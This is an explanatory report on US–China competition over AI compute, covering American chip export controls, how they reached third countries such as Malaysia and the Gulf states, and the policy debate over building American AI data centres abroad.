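# US–China Competition over AI and the Countries That Host the Computing

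## AI chips, data centres and how US export rules reached third countries

American companies design most of the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and since October 2022 the United States government has restricted their sale to China. The restrictions have drawn other countries into the rivalry. Data centres with American chips can be built wherever there is land, electricity and money, and their users can be in another country. Several Gulf states, above all the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, want to host such data centres, as do Malaysia, Singapore and some of their neighbours. Officials and analysts in Washington disagree about whether American firms should supply chips to these data centres, and on what terms. The Chinese government also has an interest in who builds them and who may use them.

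### Why compute matters and how to measure it

AI developers need processing capacity, or "compute", to train a model, which means adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts its data well. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition, but the amount of it is enormous. Developers need compute again every time somebody uses the finished model, a stage called inference. *The H20 Problem*, a 2025 paper from the think tank Institute for Progress, describes inference as central to training and to the abilities of finished models, since newer models improve partly by producing many trial answers and learning from the good ones. A country short of chips therefore serves fewer users and improves its models more slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, expected that models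 might keep improving as developers increased their scale.

To control chips, BIS needs a number for how powerful each one is. The US export regulations use total processing performance (TPP), and Compute Law Blog gives their formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the number of combined multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform, in trillions per second. The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Including bit length, the size of the numbers involved, stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, the chip that set the standard in 2023, performs about 990 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 990 × 8, or roughly 15,800. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with about 50,000 H100s, which also gives about 15,800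 per chip.

To add up different chips, analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, uses the common method of dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. On Nvidia's published specifications, the B200, from the later Blackwell generation, counts as a little over two H100s.

| Nvidia chip | 8-bit multiply-and-add steps (trillions per second) | TPP | H100e |
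|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | about 2,400 | 0.15 |
| H100 | 990 | about 15,800 | 1 |
| B200 | 2,250 | about 36,000 | 2.3 |

Both measures count only arithmetic. The H20, which Nvidia designed to stay under the US limits for China, has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, yet the Institute for Progress puts it 20 per cent ahead at inference, where a chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory. H100e totals are therefore good for comparing orders of magnitude but too crude for fine comparisons, and ChinaTalk uses them with a similar caveat.

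### What a large data centre needs

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, modelled a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. Chips and servers cost about the same everywhere and make up the large majority of the capital cost, so cheap land or labour has little effect on the result. In the United States, electricity costs less than a tenth of the data centre's yearly revenue.

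Getting electricity quickly is much harder than paying for it. A site needs permits, a grid connection or its own generators, and equipment that is often in short supply. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million over its life, while doubling its power price would cost $441 million. The researchers estimated that getting from project approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, before any delay from the war in Iran. They warn that individual projects vary widely. Sites also need cooling because the chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Developers install liquid cooling, and cooling is cheaper in a cold climate such as Finland's.

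Since power is the scarce input, the industry measures data centres by electrical capacity, usually in gigawatts (thousands of megawatts) for the largest sites. Chip counts are less useful because operators replace chips every three to six years and each generation does more work than the last, while the power connection stays. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ran an estimated 100,000 Blackwell chips on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025, or roughly half a million chips per gigawatt. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power draw of the world's whole stock of AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. These two figures imply that a gigawatt supports between 1.2 and 1.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

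### Where the compute is

For about a year, the standard figure came from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Its count of known computer clusters put about three-quarters of their performance in the United States as of May 2025, with China second at 15 per cent. The institute's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, gave a broader estimate based on customs records and production data. It found that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes for itself. The remaining 18 per cent or so is spread across the rest of the world, including Europe, Japan, India, the Gulf and Southeast Asia.

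The American share of new compute has been rising. It was between 60 and 63 per cent in 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures reproduced in Banyan Hill's investors' newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. China received 18 per cent of the chips by number over the whole period but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, because its chips were weaker on average. Epoch's two estimates of China's share, 15 and then 10 per cent, measure different things, since one counted clusters and the other counts shipments, so the fall does not show that China lost ground. The Chinese figure is probably the least reliable of these, because smugglers have a strong incentive to falsify customs papers.

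The total behind these shares is growing very fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100e, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. That figure is already out of date. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Epoch AI's *AI chips* records shipments of 2 million H100e from a single product line, the processors Broadcom supplies for Google.

Many large clusters serve customers over the network, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes, so a machine's location does not determine who benefits from it. Its owner may also be based in another country. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever it was located.

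A Chinese company has four ways to obtain compute:

- It can import American chips legally, under licences that BIS grants case by case for models below a performance ceiling.
- It can buy chips made in China, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series.
- It can buy smuggled chips, which intermediaries usually route through a third country.
- It can rent chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the network, without ever taking possession.

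ChinaTalk added up all four in April 2026 and arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. It also made a separate estimate from what China's models would need and got nearly the same number, though it claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. The 2.8 million is about a sixth of Stanford's world total, well above the tenth that Epoch AI finds physically in China. Rented chips and differences in method presumably explain the gap.

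### How US law follows a chip abroad

A US licence requirement still applies after a chip leaves the United States. The regulations cover exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers between users within a foreign country. If a Malaysian firm lawfully buys a server with restricted chips and resells it to Shanghai without a licence, that re-export breaks US law, even if no American takes part.

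Most of these chips have never been in the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and other firms in Asia build the servers. US jurisdiction over the chips rests on the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to certain foreign-made goods because they were made with American technology.

The foreign direct product rule has a product scope and a second scope based on the destination, end use or end user, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains. A transaction needs a licence only if it falls within both. Under the *AI Diffusion Rule* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an item falls within the product scope for AI chips if it is the direct product of listed technology or software subject to US regulations and is itself on the control list as an advanced chip or a computer containing one. Practically every leading AI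 chip meets this test, because chip designers everywhere use American design software and factories use American tools. Whether a licence is required then depends on where the chip is going and who will receive it, and BIS has kept widening this second scope.

### How the rules spread, 2022 to 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It required licences to send advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China and Macau, and it restricted chipmaking equipment. In the preamble to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS described its aim as military, writing that AI models trained on such chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance tools. Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just below the rule's thresholds.

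The October 2023 rule closed that gap and extended the controls beyond China. BIS dropped a criterion based on how fast chips exchange data with one another, which Nvidia had designed around, and set a top control level for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of an H100's. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 reached the same level if their "performance density", roughly TPP divided by chip area, was 5.92 or higher. Without the density test, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from more small chips. A lower band of controls covered less powerful chips.

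The same rule extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to more than forty countries. They include Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman, Egypt, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, according to a lawyers' briefing on Mondaq (2023). BIS had seen Chinese organisations using third countries to divert or access restricted items, according to a second briefing on Mondaq (2023). BIS would presume approval of licences for most of the newly added countries, and presume denial for China and other states under a US arms embargo.

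A third change required any company headquartered in China or another embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered in one, to get a licence for controlled chips wherever in the world it took delivery. This covered a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, but Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were all missing from the country list, so locally owned data centres there could buy the best chips without a licence and rent them to whomever they liked. BIS knew of the problem and asked in the same document for public comment on the risks of cloud providers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the computing-policy researcher Lennart Heim said that a missile has to be in its owner's hands to be useful, whereas AI chips work just as well for someone using them remotely from abroad.

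In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement that sorted countries into three tiers. In May 2025, days before it was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The 2023 rules therefore stayed in force, which required licences for exports to the Gulf but not to most of Southeast Asia. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* links this gap to the rapid growth of data centres in places such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power. The ownership test also caused confusion, and BIS had to issue guidance in 2026 confirming that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms had needed licences since 2023 (Quartz, 2026).

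The United States loosened its chip export controls in early 2026, then tightened them again in November. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic and has more memory, falls below the TPP limit, but the B200 exceeds it. Reuters reports that officials approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Washington also settled terms with individual Gulf governments. In November the administration formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and imposed licence requirements on five countries, which The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) lists as Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also restricted chip sales to data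 centres outside the United States that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms, so a foreign operator's right to buy American chips now depends partly on its customers.

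## The case for keeping the largest chip clusters out of third countries

People who want tight limits on chip exports (restrictors) argue that compute is the one input to AI in which the United States is far ahead of China. David Feith (2026), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, granted in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, that China has excellent engineers, plentiful energy and a government willing to spend. He still expected compute to be decisive, because developers with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. He put Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best, and cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's 2026 output would equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, against 6.89 million for American production.

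Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that a lead in compute compounds. Researchers with more chips can test more ideas, so they find more ways to get a better model from the same hardware, and AI models increasingly do some of that research. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped Chinese firms from obtaining American compute and copying American models. The company competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from such a policy. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, ChinAI accused the company of unfounded confidence and of ignoring contrary evidence.

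If compute is decisive and China has so little, Chinese models should be far behind, yet Anthropic itself described the American lead in May 2026 as "at least several months". Supporters of restrictions reply that Chinese developers stay close by using American chips they were never meant to have, and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. This is plausible, but how much it explains depends on how much compute Chinese firms get this way, and the estimates are imprecise. Feith cites a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents for smuggled chips.

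### Why the location of a chip matters to restrictors

Once a chip is abroad, its owner can resell it or rent it out. A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party focused on renting. It cites ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which reportedly arranged for a company called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani's hardware was worth about $100 million before the deal. Feith argues more generally that when a Chinese company rents a chip abroad, the chip stays outside China but most of the strategic benefit goes there.

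Chinese firms could also rent chips inside the United States, and some probably do. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that they prefer third countries because Washington has more legal and practical power to gather intelligence on its own territory. If so, moving a data centre from Virginia to Johor makes it harder for the American government to see who is using it.

Supporters of restrictions also worry about the host governments. In ChinaTalk's discussion of the AI Diffusion Rule, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, compared data centres with chip factories. Asian governments attracted those factories with subsidies, and the American share of world chip production fell from nearly 40 per cent in 1990 to under 20 per cent. Washington is now spending billions to win some of it back. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have more than a trillion dollars between them and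 want data centres. Goodrich feared that in ten years America's AI would be in a desert, under governments friendly with Russia and China.

A host government that changed sides would hold the buildings, the power supply and possibly the chips. Washington could refuse to sell it more chips, but those already installed would keep working for years. This part of the case is a judgement about the future of particular governments. Goodrich offered an analogy for it but did not estimate how likely a change of sides is.

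### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have worked

In its last week, the Biden administration built a licensing system around these worries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argues that every export of advanced AI carries some risk of theft, even to an ally. It also accepts that other countries need chips to benefit from AI and that American companies need some large clusters abroad. The framework therefore required a licence for top-level AI chips everywhere in the world, with exceptions based on the size of the order and how far officials trusted the country and the company.

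The first tier contained the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could buy chips for use there without a licence if they certified that they would not resell the chips to firms from outside the group, or rent such firms enough compute to train a frontier model. The exception depended on headquarters as well as location, so a firm with an Indian parent could not use it for a data centre in Germany.

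Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo were at the other end, and BIS would continue to presume denial for them. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists more than twenty, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Everyone else fell into the middle tier, where India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland sat beside Yemen. Buyers in these countries had several ways to get chips, each with its own ceiling:

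| Route for a middle-tier country | Ceiling in TPP | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year, no licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per company per country, end of 2025 | 1,583 million | 100,000 |
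| The same, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

A validated end user is a company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has checked in advance and allows to import chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants had to disclose their dealings with Chinese government and military bodies. Approved companies had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for its own sensitive cloud services, account for their chips twice a year and accept inspections. Under BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, their chips did not count against the host country's cap. BIS set their ceilings about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought developers would need for the most advanced models.

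Companies based in the first tier could apply for a "universal" version of the status, which allowed them to build in any country outside the barred group. In return they accepted limits on where they put their compute. An American cloud company had to keep at least half of its total AI compute in the United States, and could place no more than a quarter outside the first tier and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. Most big cloud companies already met the first two limits, since more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity was in the United States and more than three-quarters in the first tier. The limits would have kept that pattern in place as the industry grew.

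BIS also controlled model weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Someone who steals a model's weights once has most of what the developer paid for and can copy it without limit. The rule required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS would presume denial for destinations outside the first tier. First-tier companies could still store their own models in middle-tier countries if they met security conditions.

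BIS exempted models whose weights the developer had published. It also exempted unpublished models less capable than the best published one, because there was little reason to steal them. Providers could still offer access to their models online, so a business in Kuala Lumpur could keep using American AI whether or not Malaysia had the chips.

### What the cap would have meant for Malaysia

Malaysia was building data centres faster than almost any other middle-tier country. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), used industry projections that Malaysia's capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. Nearly half of that, about 1.7 gigawatts, was designed for advanced AI chips.

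A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the ordinary national cap of 790 million would have allowed about 22,000 of them. At half a million Blackwell chips per gigawatt, those would use about 45 megawatts, less than 3 per cent of the planned AI capacity. ByteDance's 36,000 chips come to about 1.3 billion TPP, more than one and a half times the cap. If the Malaysian government had given the assurances that doubled the cap, ByteDance alone would have used more than four-fifths of it.

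Larger projects would have needed validated status. One approved Malaysian company could have installed about 140,000 B200s by 2027, which would draw some 280 megawatts, and BIS set no limit on how many companies it could approve. About six such companies could have filled the planned buildings. American cloud companies could also have filled part of them. A company with 2 million H100e worldwide, for example, could have placed 140,000 in Malaysia under the 7 per cent limit, though Harithas thought Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment there would exceed it.

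Malaysia's cap was low enough to push every large project into a process where BIS could first look at the owner, the operator and the customers, so it was not really a ceiling. Aolani would have had to apply before it installed ByteDance's chips, and BIS could have refused. Harithas acknowledged that the same process might even have been an improvement for a country like the UAE, which had needed a licence for each shipment since 2023.

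Harithas also warned that the cap would shrink over time, since 50,000 H100s equal only about 13,000 of Nvidia's later GB300s. That comparison is a little misleading, because the smaller number of GB300s does the same amount of arithmetic. The cap would have tightened because it stayed fixed while the rest of the world's compute multiplied. The computing power of 50,000 H100s is already about 0.3 per cent of Stanford's latest estimate of the world total.

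### Would capped countries have drifted away?

Chip and cloud companies complained about lost sales under the rule. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis doubted that Nvidia could sell the same chips elsewhere, because the West was short of data centres to put them in. Harithas had a longer-term worry that he called strategic drift.

He thought it naive to expect rich, ambitious countries to accept a rule designed to keep them a generation behind. They would comply in public, use up their allocations and start to reduce their dependence on Washington, much as Western governments try to reduce theirs on China. Few would switch fully to Beijing's side. He expected some to pool money and develop modest chips of their own, good enough for everyday industrial use. Many would also build on open models, which anyone can download and run, and Chinese developers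 such as DeepSeek were the most prolific suppliers of these. The United States would then have lost influence over these countries even though they remained formally aligned with it.

Some readers replied that most of these countries were never going to train frontier models anyway. Harithas answered that telling a country it is unlikely to win is very different from forbidding it to try.

Defenders of the rule replied that countries could not turn to China for chips instead. Goodrich said that China could not make enough AI chips for its own companies, and that nobody had found a large data centre outside China filled with Chinese-made ones. A buyer in Thailand would also have to rewrite its software to run on Huawei's system, which he thought few people outside the United States and China had the skills to do. He also considered the ordinary cap generous, since it would have let any middle-tier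 country match the 44,000-processor machine that had just become the fastest supercomputer in an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

Harithas agreed with much of this. He put Huawei one to two generations behind Nvidia and did not expect it to fill the gap soon. The two sides were arguing about different periods. Lennart Heim, who broadly defended the rule, conceded the point that matters most for Harithas's case, that China's weakness in 2025 might not last. Heim said the most likely way for the policy to fail was for officials to assume it would, and he wanted the government to keep checking.

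Restrictors have since turned this objection into an argument against selling chips to China. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba data centres are spread across poorer countries because of American sales to China. Chinese firms that can import, smuggle or rent Nvidia chips for their own use have Chinese chips left over to export. Feith likewise warned that selling more chips to China would help it build AI infrastructure in third countries. On this view, China's chip supply matters more than the resentment of middle-tier governments. This is a reasonable answer on hardware, but it does not address open models, which can cross borders without chip exports.

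Harithas proposed keeping the tiers and adding one between the first and the middle, with higher caps and faster approvals for countries that had invested heavily and agreed to enforce American controls. He expected the incoming Trump administration to keep the rule and probably extend it, because the threat of a cap would be useful in negotiations.

### Why the rule was dropped

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind it. Officials promised a much simpler rule and called this one "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to hold back American innovation, in a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Kharon, which researches sanctions and trade risks, read the change as a narrower focus on China's access. BIS issued new guidance the same day on how companies should avoid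 supplying China. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break US export law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

BIS did not issue the simpler rule. It sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). With the old rule unenforced but not yet rescinded, companies had to judge the risk themselves, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

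By dropping the caps, the United States avoided a dispute with most of the world's governments, including close partners such as Poland and India. BIS, which has limited enforcement capacity, also avoided having to license chips worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the result as an opening for AI cooperation with countries that the rule would have restricted. No one can know whether those countries would have drifted away from the United States under the caps, since the caps never took effect.

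When BIS stopped enforcing the Biden administration's new rule, it gave up the chance to see where large clusters were going before anyone built them, along with the conditions on renting chips to outsiders. Feith argues that it also opened a gap by accident. The rule had absorbed the administration's 2023 restrictions on Chinese-owned companies abroad, and once enforcement stopped, some Chinese subsidiaries in Southeast Asia apparently began buying Blackwell servers. BIS did not issue guidance that they needed licences until 31 May 2026. If BIS had had a replacement ready when it announced the change, it would have avoided a year of doubt.

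Few advocates of restriction now want the tiers back. Feith said the administration had "some good reasons" for abandoning them. He and Anthropic both support selling American AI to trusted partners, and neither asks for country caps. Their proposals target Chinese users wherever the chips are. Feith urged the Senate to pass one bill that would require chipmakers to build in ways to detect diversion and another, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let BIS control chip rentals as it controls chip exports. The House committee wants BIS to require a licence before any Chinese entity rents a controlled chip.

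## The case for building American AI systems in third countries

People who want to sell American AI abroad (promoters) also want to stay ahead of China, but they fear losing other countries' business to Chinese firms. They expect these countries to build AI data centres whatever Washington does. They argue that Chinese firms will supply the chips, cloud services and models if American firms do not, and that a country will find it hard to change suppliers later.

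### Why promoters expect customers to stay

Customers tend to stay with an AI system because its parts depend on one another. Most developers of advanced models write software with CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and would have to rewrite much of it to switch to Huawei's chips. Government departments also build up records, trained staff and procedures around the system. The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* gives the example of a health ministry that buys American diagnostic tools. The ministry adopts American standards for privacy, security and auditing along with the tools, and can hardly reverse the choice once the system is running.

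The Trump administration has made this reasoning its policy. President Trump set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and one of the plan's three parts covers diplomacy and security abroad. Nvidia, which has an obvious commercial interest, holds the same view. In 2025 its co-founder, Jensen Huang, called the American chip controls a failure because Chinese companies had responded by developing their own chips.

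Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the argument although he does not sell chips. He grants that China cannot yet make enough advanced chips to equip data centres of several gigawatts abroad, but expects that it may be able to within a few years. He wants the United States to use that time to tie the Gulf to American technology. Because the Chinese competition that promoters warn of is mostly in the future, early American sales help only if customers stay once they have an alternative.

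### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 President Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to promote the sale of complete AI systems abroad. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, such a "full-stack" package contains chips and servers, data-centre storage and cloud services, data pipelines, AI models and security software. A foreign government can buy one package instead of negotiating with each supplier. William Kimmitt, the official in charge, said in the International Trade Administration's call for proposals that he wanted the world's AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values".

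Companies apply to the American AI Exports Program in consortia. The Commerce Department excludes Chinese companies and technology, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), but firms from allied countries can join an American-led consortium. By the end of June 2026 the department had received 78 applications, three times as many as officials expected, and some officials warned that they were short of staff (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026)).

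In November the department chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies that include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. It now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. American commercial officers will offer the consortia's packages to foreign buyers, and the chosen groups get faster review of export licences and priority for federal financing. They do not get an export contract, as Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports. Since 30 November, companies can also form a group for a single deal and supply only the parts it needs.

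Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, agree with the programme's purpose but object that it could easily be credited with sales that would have happened anyway. Microsoft, for example, does not need a commercial attaché to find customers in Abu Dhabi. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) advised the department to concentrate its money and staff on "swing markets", where private firms would invest less than American strategy calls for. In a country with poor credit, a federal loan might decide whether a ministry buys an American system or a Chinese one. Sales in such places would be the best evidence that the programme works. As of early December there were none, since the department had chosen the consortia less than three weeks earlier.

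### A Gulf "stack" tied to American firms

Among the promoters, Soliman has the most ambitious proposal. He wants the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE) to build a shared AI "stack", from power stations and data centres to models and applications. Saudi Arabia and the UAE would build first, and the others would connect later through a common electricity grid, pooled computing and matching data laws. American firms would supply the chips and much of the expertise. The Gulf would then sell computing to the Middle East, Africa and South Asia, whose governments might otherwise buy from China.

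He argues that the Gulf states and American companies each have what the other lacks. The Gulf states hold about a fifth of the world's natural gas reserves and four of its ten largest sovereign wealth funds, while American companies have the chips but are running short of power. He therefore wants a formal agreement in which Washington would treat Gulf states as trusted partners and move faster both to approve chip exports to them and to review their investments in American companies. With enough chips, he thinks, the region could take 5 to 10 per cent of new AI processors worldwide over the next decade, compared with less than 5 per cent for Europe.

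The energy argument has limits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the Gulf states generated a little over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States. The planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and the 6.6 gigawatts that the Saudi company Humain wants by about 2034 would use about 100 terawatt-hours a year at full load, an eighth of what the region generated in 2023. The cables that join the Gulf grids carry at most 1.2 gigawatts, so a shared Gulf grid is still a long way off.

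Soliman also concedes that a chip installed in the Gulf may be one fewer for Europe or another ally while factories cannot make enough. Data centres in the Gulf therefore relieve a shortage in America only while American companies have more chips than they can power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said his company was in that position. If chips become scarcer than power again, Gulf sites will compete with American ones for the same supply. Soliman proposes building more chip factories, possibly including one in the Gulf run by TSMC, but this would take years.

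### Exporting with security conditions

In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for CNAS, Egan (2025) tries to promote American AI abroad while addressing the concerns of those who favor restrictions. She would keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and its closest allies, and supply partners elsewhere with smaller quantities of chips under security conditions. She also wants stricter enforcement against smuggling. Her priority partners are the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, India, Australia and Britain, and she would offer the last two a part in frontier work.

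Egan hopes to draw "swing states", which could work with either power, towards the United States. The Gulf monarchies fit the label because they do business with both powers and have enough money and energy to interest both. They will probably prefer American technology as long as they expect it to be the best. Like Harithas, Egan fears that restriction alone would push such countries towards other suppliers. She would also offer them technical protections for their data, and good applications that run on American models so that they feel less need for enormous clusters of their own.

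The line between frontier and ordinary computing will move, however. According to Egan, better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, a developer needs an eighth as much after two years, so a cluster too small to train today's best models could train equally capable ones in 2028. Keeping frontier computing at home therefore gives the United States time, and officials would have to keep revising the limits on everyone else.

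### Building with democracies instead

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment paper *The Compute Coalition*, agree with Soliman that the United States cannot build enough at home, because its grid is growing slowly and legislators in several states have proposed blocking new data centres. They would still work with the Gulf, but they want most of the foreign capacity in democracies, using sources such as Canada's hydroelectric power, northern Europe's wind and Australia's sun. The United States, its allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone.

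They used their model of a 100-megawatt data centre to find out what would bring companies to these countries. It covers twelve years, starting from a rental price of $10 an hour for each of Nvidia's GB200 units and 70 per cent use. The model subtracts running costs, taxes and new chips every four years. It then discounts future money by about 6 per cent a year, since a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, and adds the estimated value of the business at the end. An American site is worth about $10 billion on this calculation. The researchers then changed one assumption at a time:

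| Change to the American site | Loss of value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | 877 |
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| No state tax incentives | 338 |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60 per cent of it | 172 |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | 60 |

They conclude that governments should shorten the wait for permits and power before they subsidise electricity or cut taxes. Most of the cost of delay comes from the discount rate. At 6 per cent, delaying every later payment by a year cuts its present value by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7 per cent. On $10 billion that is about $570 million, close to the model's estimate. At 3 per cent, a year's delay would cost about half as large a share of the site's value, and doubling the power price would probably matter more. Companies racing each other for customers are more likely to act as if their rate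 were above 6 per cent, so the conclusion is reasonable for the present boom.

The case is weaker for countries with very expensive power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put British industrial electricity at about three times the American price. The model's figures imply a loss of about $880 million if data centres paid that much, the same as the loss from an 18-month delay. Getting a site running takes only ten months longer in Britain than in the United States, so the price of electricity could matter more there than the delay.

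The UAE ranks first among the ten countries, with a site there worth about 3.5 per cent more than one in the United States, and Germany ranks last. The countries are so close that a difference of a few months could change their order. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth, and if India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second.

These rankings leave out the war in Iran, during which Iranian forces struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain in March 2026. The researchers therefore added two scenarios. In a short war that delays projects by six months, a site in the UAE would be worth 1.7 per cent less than an American one. In a long war, with a year's delay, higher construction costs and insurance at 1 per cent of the investment each year, it would be worth 7.8 per cent less and the UAE would drop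 to sixth. Insurance may cost more than the long-war scenario assumes, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that insurers were charging $5 million for $100 million of cover, although such quotes may not last.

The model explains why companies went to Abu Dhabi before the war, so the case for a coalition has to be mainly political. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think powerful AI is safer under governments that voters and courts can check, and they point to the Gulf states' ties with China and interest in surveillance. They propose faster permits at home, a mutual fast track for investment between allies, common safety tests and, more ambitiously, preferential access to American chips for members. Preferential access would resemble the tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule, except that allies would negotiate the terms.

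The plan depends on allies building much faster. In June 2025 the European Commission was collecting expressions of interest in its planned "Gigafactories", which are large AI data centres, while OpenAI's Texas site was receiving its first chips. A year later nobody had started building a Gigafactory. Soliman would add that Canada and Norway will stay American allies whether or not they host the chips, while American influence in the Gulf could shrink if China takes its place. Washington has taken some steps to cooperate with allies, including a State Department programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

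### Who gains leverage from dependence

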